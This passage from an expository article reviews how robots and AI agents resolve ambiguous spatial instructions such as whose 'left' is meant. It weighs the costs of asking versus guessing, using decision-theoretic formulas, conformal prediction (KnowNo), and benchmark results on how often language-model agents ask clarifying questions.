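A robot considered both viewpoints by locating its partner and calculating how the scene would look from its partner's position. The hearer then tested whether the words made sense from either viewpoint. This worked without any word for the viewpoint, but the hearer had to do extra conversions.

Steels and Loetzsch then had the agents include the viewpoint in the message, using words they invented. For one agent, "fupowi votozu" meant that the ball ended up on the right from the speaker's viewpoint. Marking the viewpoint greatly reduced the hearer's extra conversions but didn't raise the success rate. The rate was slightly lower at first, because the agents had more words to agree on, and reached a similar level in longer runs.

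A round could count as a success even when the two robots understood a word differently. In one successful round, the speaker used a word to mean that the ball had ended up on the right, while the hearer took it to mean that the ball had moved to the right.

The hearers could manage without being told whose right was meant because they had already seen the ball move. If it had rolled to the speaker's right and the hearer's left, "right" was true only from the speaker's viewpoint. A robot told to move a cup to the right can't check the word this way, because the cup hasn't moved yet. The two viewpoints give it two possible destinations, so stating the viewpoint in an instruction can prevent mistakes as well as save effort.

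### Choosing words to suit the listener

A robot also has to choose a frame when it describes something to a person. *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction* reports that users found objects faster when a robot described the objects from the user's viewpoint. Liu and colleagues first released a more flexible method in 2021, in which the robot estimates which frame the listener is likely to use for each phrase.

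These estimates come from 130 people who were asked to describe objects to a partner across a table. More than half of the 933 descriptions used phrases such as "near the car", which don't depend on a frame of reference. The rest contained 463 usable spatial phrases, whose frames depended heavily on the reference object.

| Reference object | Speaker's viewpoint | Listener's viewpoint | Object's own sides | Absolute |
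|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker ("on my left") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The listener ("on your left") | 4.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| An object with a front, such as a car | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 0.5% |
| An object without a front, such as a block | 66.7% | 20.1% | 11.8% | 1.4% |

The robot uses these percentages to predict how a listener will interpret each possible description:

chance of picking an object = sum over frames of (chance of using the frame × chance of picking the object in that frame)

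In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the robot and the listener face each other. The listener has a 60% chance of using their own viewpoint and a 40% chance of using the robot's. "The object in front of the square" means object A from the listener's viewpoint and object D from the robot's, so the listener picks A 60% of the time and D 40%. If the robot wants the listener to pick D, it should say "behind the square", which would work 60% of the time.

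A different reference object may do better still. The robot favours reference objects for which one frame clearly dominates, and measures the uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the chance of each frame. H is 0 when the frame is certain and rises as the frames become more equally likely. The percentages in the table give an H of 0 for the speaker, 0.25 for the listener, 0.57 for an object with a front and 1.31 for an object without one. So if both descriptions fit, the robot will choose "on your left" over "to the left of the block".

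Liu and colleagues tested the method on 72 people, who pointed to the objects that a robot described. The participants chose correctly almost 80% of the time, more often than with any of the four other methods tested, which included always using the robot's viewpoint and always using the listener's.

A weakness of the estimates is that they describe how people speak, when the robot needs to know how people interpret what it says. Someone who uses their own perspective when saying "left of the block" may not assume the robot's perspective when the robot says it. The program also takes "front" to be the direction the viewer is looking, so "in front of the block" seems to mean the far side. That fits the tendency Beller and colleagues found among Mandarin speakers, but it would mislead most English speakers.

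### Converting the request and keeping both answers

*Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (Xie, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a contest in spatial reasoning for robots. One of the contest's three tasks was to mark points in an empty space in a given direction from an object, such as "to the right of the chair".

The system's main model, RoboBrain2.5, tended to answer from the camera's view. Xie and colleagues first told it how to convert directions, but it did this unreliably, so they split the work into steps. A small language model picks out the reference object, in this case the chair, and RoboBrain2.5 judges which way the chair faces. The system then looks up the converted direction in a fixed table, which turns "right" into "left" if the chair faces the camera. RoboBrain2.5 answers both the original request and the converted one, and the system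 merges the two sets of points.

Conversion raised the success rate on this task by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the other settings. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 350 questions, including 122 of this kind. If so, conversion led to only two to four more correct answers. The winning version gained two, which added about 0.6 points to its overall score of 80.9%.

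Most of the improvement came from two other changes that Xie and colleagues made on some tasks. They added instructions to the prompt and made the model's reply begin with the marker that normally opens its reasoning. Together, these changes raised the success rate on questions about whether an object would fit in a space from 40.0% to 83.8%, which added about 13 points to the overall score.

Merging the answers also means the system never chooses a frame of reference. A robot with one cup would have to choose a frame, as in AlloEgo-VLM's simulated robot test.

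### The same goal in different words

Many newer robots don't have a separate step for selecting a frame. A "world-action model" takes an instruction and camera images, and produces the robot's movements along with a prediction of what the cameras will see next. Developers therefore can't look up which frame the model uses, as they could with Giraffe, and have to find out by testing it.

*Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in 864 simulated runs. One instruction was to move a mustard bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box". Another was to move it so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle", which describes the same arrangement.

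The study tests whether a model uses a frame of reference consistently, not which frame it uses. The two sentences mean the same thing from the person's viewpoint, the robot's or a camera's, as long as the model interprets both from the same viewpoint. A model that always used the wrong viewpoint should therefore do equally badly with both. The researchers scored every direction from the robot's viewpoint, which the instructions didn't mention.

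On average, the models reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often when the sentence started from the object to be moved than when it started from the reference object. For the mustard bottle, they succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with the first wording and in 2 of 24 with the second. They also did better, on average, with a short command such as "place the mustard bottle on the table to the right of the raisin box" than with the second wording.

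Part of the problem seems to be how the models interpret language. Abbas and colleagues gave the text of ten goals to the language model that reads instructions for FLUX 3 Action, one of the robot models. It interpreted all ten correctly when the sentence started from the object to be moved, but only four when it started from the reference object, reversing the direction in the other six. Misread language can't explain everything, though, because the language model behind Cosmos3 Nano interpreted all the text correctly, and Nano still did worse in robot runs when the wording changed.

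The scores also need careful reading. Three of the twelve goals were already met before the robot moved. When asked to put a cube behind a bowl, Nano succeeded in seven of eight runs if the sentence started from the bowl, and in none if it started from the cube. But in at least one of those seven, it had moved the bowl instead of the cube. The requested arrangement appeared at some point in 43.2% of runs but was in place at the end in only 21.8%. A developer who wants to know whether a robot understood "left" therefore has to check which object it moved, where that object ended up, and whose left the test counts as correct.

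## Weighing a question against a guess

A robot told to "put the ball to the left of the car" may find two possible places for the ball. It can ask which one the person meant, or it can pick the likelier one. Asking takes a little of the person's time, even if the question wasn't needed. A correct guess avoids that interruption, but a wrong one usually causes more trouble than the question would have.

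Let p be the chance that the likelier reading is right, L the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. A guess costs (1 − p)L on average, so the robot should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose p is 0.8. A misplaced ball adds 60 seconds, because the person has to notice it, explain, and wait while the robot moves it. A question and its answer take 8 seconds. Guessing therefore adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If p were 0.9, guessing would add only 6 seconds on average, and the robot should guess. The two options take equal time on average when p is about 0.87.

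### Acting and saying so

The robot can also start moving and say, "I'm putting it on your left." Suppose the announcement takes 1 second, and the person can stop a wrong move early enough that it wastes 20 seconds instead of 60.

| Option | Cost if the likelier reading is right | Cost if it is wrong | Average when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
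| Act and state the reading | 1 | 21 | 5 |

With these costs, the robot should ask when p is below 0.65, act silently when it is above 0.975, and state its reading when p is between the two. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used the same kind of calculation for LookOut, an email assistant that could offer to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted this, then did nothing if the chance was low, asked if it was moderate, and opened the calendar if it was high.

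The statement has to name the frame, because a person who hears "I'm putting it on the left" will take it to mean the left they had in mind.

The person also has to speak up when the statement is wrong, and people often don't. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, analysed 2,007 remarks that 16 Swedish speakers made to a system giving walking directions in a virtual city. The system sometimes repeated what it had heard and carried on, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" When it had misheard, users failed to correct it 82% of the time.

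If people at the table missed as many mistakes, and each missed mistake cost the full 60 seconds, stating would cost

1 + 0.2 × (0.18 × 20 + 0.82 × 60) ≈ 11.6 seconds

and asking would be better again. Stating beats asking only if the person catches more than 62.5% of the mistakes. People watching a robot arm may do better than Skantze's users, who often didn't recognise what the short spoken phrases were for.

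### Drilling a hole

Suppose someone tells the robot to drill a hole "to the left of the cabinet", which could mean the left as the person faces the cabinet or the cabinet's own left. Filling and repainting a wrong hole takes an hour, or 3,600 seconds. If p is still 0.8, a silent guess wastes 720 seconds on average. Stating the reading while drilling raises the average to 721 seconds, because the statement takes a second and the correction comes too late to save the wall. Asking still takes 8 seconds, so guessing would be better only if p were above about 99.8%.

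Before an action it can't undo, such as drilling, the robot should wait for a clear yes. If it only announced its interpretation and waited a few seconds, it would be treating silence as agreement, and if people missed 82% of the mistakes, wrong holes would still waste an average of 590 seconds.

Skantze found a similar contrast between serious and minor mistakes. Mishearing a user's destination added about 262 syllables to the conversation, and by Skantze's formulas the system should accept a destination without checking only when its confidence is above 96%. A question was never worth asking when a user mentioned a two-storey building, because that detail did little to narrow down where they were.

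### Several readings and several actions

With more than two readings, the robot can calculate the expected value of information, which is how much better it expects to do after hearing the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from decision theory to language models. The value of acting now is

V = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where b(θ) is the chance of reading θ and U(θ, a) is how well action a turns out if θ is right. The value of a question is

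Σ P(y) V(after answer y) − V

summed over the possible answers y. The robot should ask the question with the highest value, provided that value exceeds its cost. With two readings and an answer that settles the matter, the value is (1 − p)L, as before.

The best question depends on which actions are available. In the original table scene, the person's left is west, the car's is north and the robot's is east. Suppose the chances that the person means each of these are 50%, 30% and 20%, and any mistake wastes 60 seconds. The robot can ask either "do you mean your left?" or "do you mean my left?" The table gives the expected time lost, in seconds, excluding the time spent on the question.

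| Places the robot can use | No question | After "your left?" | After "my left?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, north or east | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Also north-west | 12 | 12 | 0 |

In the first row, asking about the person's left is better. But if the person would accept a ball to the north-west as being on either their own left or the car's, the only remaining risk is that they meant the robot's left. Then asking about the person's left doesn't reduce the risk, but asking about the robot's left removes it.

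Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the chances and the likely answers. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing an illness 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. A model with accurate estimates should do at least as well as one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated the value of its questions.

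### When a question is worthless

A question has no value if the robot would do the same thing whatever the answer. If the person and the robot sit side by side, the answer to "my left or yours?" doesn't change where the ball goes.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which software can check whether a missing fact matters. They measure a fact's importance by the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the planner doesn't know the fact:

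Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

When Δ is 0, the same plan is best either way, and checking this doesn't require an estimate of p. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit but didn't change the best recipe, so there was no point in asking for it. A fact can sound important and still not be worth asking about. Four leading models learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than those that didn't (39–52% against 32–41%).

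A fact's value also depends on what the planner already knows. In one of the tasks, a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the other missing facts were known. Similarly, a robot has no reason to ask which way the car faces until it suspects the person means the car's own left.

Context can also settle the matter. If the person has just said "I'll always mean my left", or a wall blocks one of the two places, p is close to 1 and asking only wastes time.

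The person may also be unable to answer. Few people could say whether they want the "intrinsic" or the "relative" frame, and someone passing on another person's instruction may not know whose left that person meant. If the person at the table answered wrongly one time in ten, asking would take 8 + 0.1 × 60 = 14 seconds on average, more than the 12 for guessing. "By the window or by the door?" is easier to answer because it names places instead of frames.

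A rejection doesn't always supply the missing fact, either. When an agent in Tang and colleagues' study proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. If a robot has three possible readings of an instruction and is told only "no, that's wrong" after trying one, it still has two to choose from.

### Alternatives to asking

An image generator can draw both versions and let the user pick. This works well when a second version is easy to make and throwing one away does no harm, but a robot with only one ball can't set out both versions for the user to choose from.

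The robot can instead preview the result by shining a light on the spot where it plans to put the ball. The person doesn't have to interpret "left", and can see whether the robot has chosen the wrong car or converted a direction wrongly. But a preview takes about as much attention as a question, and someone who isn't looking will miss it.

The robot can also start with whatever every reading has in common. It has to pick up the ball wherever the ball is going, so it can ask its question while reaching. If reaching takes 8 seconds, the question adds no delay, although it still interrupts the person. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to choose the day, an example of what Horvitz calls "doing less" but doing it correctly.

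Remembering a user's habits improves later guesses. If one answer raised p from 0.8 to 0.9 for later instructions, the average time lost per guess would fall from 12 seconds to 6. The benefit depends on how steady the habit is, and the pairs discussing mugs in Dobnik and colleagues' study changed viewpoint every few messages.

### Where p comes from

A designer can estimate p from studies of what people usually mean. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the study covers a different situation. In Tversky and Hard's experiments, just mentioning an action reversed the usual answer. Records of what the system's own users turned out to mean are a better source, if the system has enough of them.

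The easiest way to estimate p is from the model's own confidence, but this can be badly misleading. If a model always takes "left" from the camera's viewpoint, it will give the same answer all 20 times it is asked the same question. This agreement shows only that the model has a fixed default reading, but it makes p look like 1 even if a third of users mean something else.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports this problem with ambiguous factual questions. The researchers wrote 539 questions with a single right answer, then removed a detail from each so that nobody could answer it without more information. The five models tested almost never asked for it. They usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so most of the 16 confidence measures rated these answers as more certain than ordinary wrong answers. Most of the models were fairly old, but in a smaller test of GPT-5.4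 and GPT-5.6, the measures also became less reliable when questions were ambiguous.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question instead of from how much the answers vary. The robot would list the person's left, the car's left and its own left before choosing one. This would show that the instruction is ambiguous, but the robot would still need evidence about people to know how likely each reading is.

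### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which corrects a language model's confidence by comparing it with known right answers. The model first suggests four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option y a confidence f(y).

Before using the robot, the designers collect examples in which they know the right action. For each example, they calculate a score:

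κ = 1 − f(right action)

A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right action. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q̂ is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st score. When a new instruction arrives, the robot keeps every action that passes the threshold:

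C = {y : f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. For example, if q̂ is 0.9, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.1. It would therefore ask for help if its confidences for two places on the table were 0.7 and 0.2, but not if they were 0.95 and 0.03.

This method, known as conformal prediction, guarantees that

P(right action is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

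It works because a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but only by asking for help 86% of the time.

In an office kitchen, KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2-L model chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help with 67% of instructions. A simpler method that added up the model's confidences had to ask for help with 81% of instructions to match that success rate. A robot that never asked chose the right plan 62% of the time.

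### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the examples. If the designers collected the examples from people standing beside the robot, the guarantee may not hold for someone across the table. It also applies only to the average over all instructions, so a robot could reach 85% overall while doing badly on "left" and "right".

The person must also give the right answer when the robot asks. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes this assumption and tries to design questions that are easier to answer. Finally, the robot needs a correct description of the scene and must carry out the chosen action properly. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

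A more basic problem is that KnowNo can't detect an ambiguity if its list of actions doesn't distinguish the possible meanings. If one option is "put the ball to the left of the car", the person can agree to it and the robot can still put the ball somewhere other than where they meant. The designers would have to write the options as positions or state the frame of reference in each one.

Ren and colleagues' test of spatial ambiguity treated "to the left of" as clear, so it didn't cover this case. Its unclear instructions used phrases such as "next to", which leave the direction open. A test with a two-armed robot came closer. One instruction was to pass an object to a person who said "I am next to the bin", when there was a bin on each side. In that test, the robot chose the right plan 84% of the time but asked for help 92% of the time.

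Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce unnecessary questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the model reason about its uncertainty before choosing, and report fewer needless questions with the guarantee intact. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model so that the robot needs help less often. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists methods that distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a difficult task, which helps because only the person can clear up the ambiguity.

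*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results from testing KnowNo and two related methods with four older language models. The test used 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair with a clear and an ambiguous version. The robot typically either always asked or never did. Having the model label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain" mostly gave more accurate results. Newer models may do better, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that a robot asks about the right instructions, because a robot that always offers the full list of options can satisfy it.

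KnowNo also has no L or c. With ε fixed at 0.15, a robot could be wrong about 15% of balls and 15% of holes, so designers need a much smaller ε for the drill.

### Unknown costs and too many questions

A rough estimate is often enough for these calculations, even if nobody knows the true figures. If p is 0.8 and a question takes 8 seconds, asking is better whenever a mistake would waste more than 40 seconds, so it is better whether repairing the wall takes ten minutes or ten hours. The estimates matter more for the ball, where asking and guessing lose similar amounts of time on average, but choosing wrongly between them wastes only a few seconds.

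Designers can also measure the burden of a question or a wrong guess. Skantze did this by counting syllables, and the count predicted users' satisfaction fairly well. Alternatively, designers can let users decide, as in LookOut, where users could set the confidence levels at which it would ask or act without putting a number on any burden.

The other objection is that small questions add up. Thirty 8-second questions take four minutes, and each may break the person's concentration. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the harm from an interruption depends on its timing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by treating every question as equally burdensome.

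A designer can allow for this by raising c with each question. If c is 8 seconds for the first question and rises by 2 seconds with each later one, it is 12 seconds for the third, the same as the figure for guessing where the ball should go. The robot should then stop asking about balls but still ask before drilling.

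## How often people and AI systems ask, and what changes it

People who follow instructions often act without asking for clarification. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The other, the builder, placed them by following the architect's instructions.

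The paper reports that questions about what an instruction meant made up 3.1% of utterances, and questions about whether the work was right, such as "like that?", made up 3.7%. The counts, 182 and 218, would be 5.4% and 6.5% of the 3,343 utterances it lists elsewhere, so the published percentages are probably based on smaller units of speech. Rates also vary with the activity. Ivanova and colleagues cite earlier work in which clarification took up about 4% of spontaneous conversation, but 11% when one person was following another's instructions.

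The players almost never asked about ambiguous references. Annotators marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, 24 to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the scene, such as "the red end". None of the 16 led a builder to ask which thing the architect meant, and only one of the 24 came near a later question. Many of these ambiguities were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder will do the same thing next whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower.

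Builders asked instead about details the architect had left out, such as a colour ("what color blocks?") or whether to repeat a pattern ("both sides or just this one?"). They also often built something and then asked "like that?", which can catch mistakes that asking first would miss. A builder can ask "my right or yours?" only after noticing that "right" is ambiguous, but an architect can spot a misplaced block even if the builder had no doubts about where to put it.

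### "The same thing on the other side"

Builders who acted without asking sometimes made a lot of extra work for themselves. In one conversation, the architect said "now the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead. The architect replied "that but on the other side", and the builder had to make extensive changes.

"The other side" doesn't specify the line that divides the two sides. Suppose the builder has placed a red block 2 steps east and 1 step south of the centre, and a blue block 3 steps east and 1 step south. The instruction then has at least three readings.

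| Reading | Red block | Blue block |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image on the west side | 2 west, 1 south | 3 west, 1 south |
| Mirror image on the north side | 2 east, 1 north | 3 east, 1 north |
| Unmirrored copy on the west side | 3 west, 1 south | 2 west, 1 south |

The first and last readings fill the same two spaces but swap the colours. With blocks of one colour, nobody would notice the difference.

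When Madge and colleagues gave this conversation to a language model, it generated a question about whether the architect meant mirroring the blocks "with respect to the y-z plane at x=0". That plane runs north to south through the centre, so the question was about the first reading. It was relevant, but an answer of "no" would have left two possible readings, and few players think in planes. "A mirror image, on the west side?" would have been easier to answer. Madge and colleagues didn't test whether the model's questions would have saved any work.

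### Comparing the models with the players

The researchers tested several models at points in the conversations where a question might help. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to the scene. The others asked about between zero and three. Most of the models asked about these references more often than people did, but none asked about most of them.

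The comparison also favours the models, because they were told in their prompt that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, so it doesn't show how often they would ask by default. Madge and colleagues conclude that the models asked less than people about the task itself, but they don't publish a count. In the three examples they print, the model and the human both asked a question. The clearer difference is that the models never checked finished work with "like that?" and never interrupted to ask whether a pattern was about to repeat.

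One of those examples depends on an unstated viewpoint. The architect asked for two orange blocks "to the right of the one you just put down". The human builder asked how to orient them, and the model asked which way the existing blocks ran. Neither asked whose right the architect meant.

Builders did raise the issue elsewhere, with questions such as "forward to my right or in front of me?" But the models received only text and coordinates, and the researchers acknowledge having trouble giving them any sense of perspective. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models handle frame-of-reference problems.

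### When nobody is watching

Asking few questions was probably efficient for the builders most of the time. The architect could see each block as the builder placed it, and moving one took seconds, so a wrong guess was easy to fix. But when an agent works unwatched for hours, a wrong assumption can affect everything it does until someone checks.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. This is also a frame-of-reference problem, since "first quarter" depends on when the year starts, just as "tomorrow" depends on the day it is said.

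To find out when an answer stops being useful, the researchers removed a detail from each task and gave it to the agent partway through. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 30% of the way through gave only 50%, and by 70% the benefit had gone. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer. The results don't support a general rule that late answers are worse than none, although the paper's abstract says they are. On coding tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never did.

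The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%.

That may not have been too late, because the evidence for an early deadline came mainly from the other tasks. On the office tasks, agents that learned the goal early did no better than those that never learned it (11% against 12%), probably because the tasks were so hard. Asking more often didn't guarantee success. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, though the models differ in other ways.

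People seem to settle more details early when a job is long. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations between clients and freelance software developers on Upwork. Of the missing requirements that clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69% came in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps don't show when the developers started work, so some of these details may have come up after work had begun.

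The team turned 100 of these jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into a test for coding agents. An agent could ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking helped more than it would on many ordinary projects, because the hidden tests required details, such as how to start the program, that an agent often couldn't guess.

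GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% after asking its own questions. Li and colleagues also quizzed the agents on the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. Across the models, the agents still got 3% to 6% of these wrong.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent that asks all its questions at the start can miss gaps that only become visible once it has looked around. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task description. A robot told to "put the ball to the left of the car" has the same difficulty if it hasn't yet seen that the person is standing across the table.

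The agents could ask a simulated expert, who replied only to questions about a real gap. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A success means at least one correct result in three tries.

| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps covered | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
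| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask, partly because the agent has to find every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task only 14% of the time (0.61⁴).

An agent doesn't have to ask about everything it isn't told. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. But by examining the project, the agents could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

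In one of the paper's examples, a user whose payments keep timing out asks for a module to retry them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know this either.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the agent could find every missing requirement by looking. The success rates of the eight leading models they tested fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction was incomplete.

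The robot at the table can likewise see which way the car faces and where the person is standing, so it only needs to ask whose left the person means.

### Does reasoning lead to more questions?

Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models ask more questions. Their fairest comparison uses one older model, Llama 2 13B, with three different prompts. It asked 276 questions with the ordinary prompt, 303 when told to "think step by step", and 327 when the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning. But that example ended with a question about which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so it may have taught the model to ask questions rather than to reason. Llama 3.3 70B asked the most questions, 383, but it was also by far the largest model.

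Fang, Li and colleagues found no such effect in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026). They deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. For example, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, a model could ask one question or write the program.

The problems needed about 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 without reasoning and 0.24 with it. It was the only model tested both ways, so the evidence on the effect of reasoning is thin, but GPT-5 also asked too few questions (0.70) while reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than needed (2.22), yet many of its questions missed the deleted details. When a problem had three gaps, the models almost never asked about all three.

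The results also varied with the type of missing information. Three of the five models tested without reasoning asked about a missing unit of measurement two-thirds of the time, but none asked more than 12.5% of the time about a missing rule for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. None of the test's ten categories covers viewpoint. The closest is whether a list is numbered from 0 or 1, which determines whether "item 3" is the fourth item or the third.

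In the Minecraft study, a model could place blocks and ask a question in the same reply, while in Fang and colleagues' test, a model had to put off its answer to ask one. This difference may explain the studies' different results just as well as reasoning does. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Telling models to ask

Models ask questions much more often when directly instructed to. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six models shortened reports of software faults and a simulated user who had the full versions. Without explicit encouragement to ask, the models started work without asking. When the researchers required them to consult the user, their success rates rose by up to 74% relative to working without help.

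It was harder to get models to ask only when necessary. When asking was optional, most models couldn't reliably tell a complete report from an incomplete one. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were right 89% and 84% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt helped only a little, and the best wording varied by model.

Some models also made poor use of the answers. When Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change, it often still searched the code for them after being told. It fixed 52% of the faults for which it had received this information and 55% of those for which it had not. A robot could similarly ask "my left or yours?" and then place the ball from its own viewpoint regardless of the answer.

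*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that first searches widely for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program. This filter resembles the rule that a question is worthless if every answer leads to the same action. With a limit of five questions, the method struck a better balance between finding the gaps and avoiding needless questions than three other methods, including simply letting the model decide. This was true for all four agents tested, which used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

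### Training them to ask

Training can also change how often models ask. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a specially trained model asked questions 64% of the time and asked good ones 52% of the time, more than double the rates of the models it was compared with. But the test used only problems that needed clarification, so it couldn't show whether the model had also started asking about clear problems.

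Trinh and colleagues guarded against this by rewarding a model both for finding gaps and for asking relevant questions. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

score = 2 × relevant × found / (relevant + found)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between database and coding tasks.

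The most detailed account of such training is for household robots. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, introduced Ask-to-Act, a task in which a simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot must explore, ask yes-or-no questions to work out which cup the user wants, and deliver it.

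The researchers trained a small vision-language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. A separate language model, with full information about the home and the user's cup, worked out which steps and questions would be useful for each task. The robot earned rewards for completing the task, completing steps along the way and asking useful questions. It lost points for every action and for asking more than a set number of questions.

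The table compares it with other systems, first in homes it hadn't seen and then in harder tasks that mostly needed more questions. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

| System | Success in new homes | Question ratio | Success in new tasks | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Same model, trained on worked examples | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
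| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with a text description of what it had explored | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o with a text description of the whole home | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

The last row shows that GPT-4o could choose good questions when it knew where everything was and had seen a few examples. Exploring the home while keeping track of the cups was harder.

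When the researchers rewarded only the practical steps, and not the questions themselves, success in new homes fell from 89.8% to 34.9%, although the robot asked even more questions (3.8 times the minimum). When they rewarded only final success, the robot never succeeded.

The trained robot asked more questions than necessary. At a ratio of 2.6, a task that needed two questions would involve about five, and at 8 seconds each, answering them would take the user roughly 40 seconds instead of 16. Limiting the robot to yes-or-no questions adds to the total, because it can't ask "which cup?" as a person could.

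### Missing viewpoints in household tests

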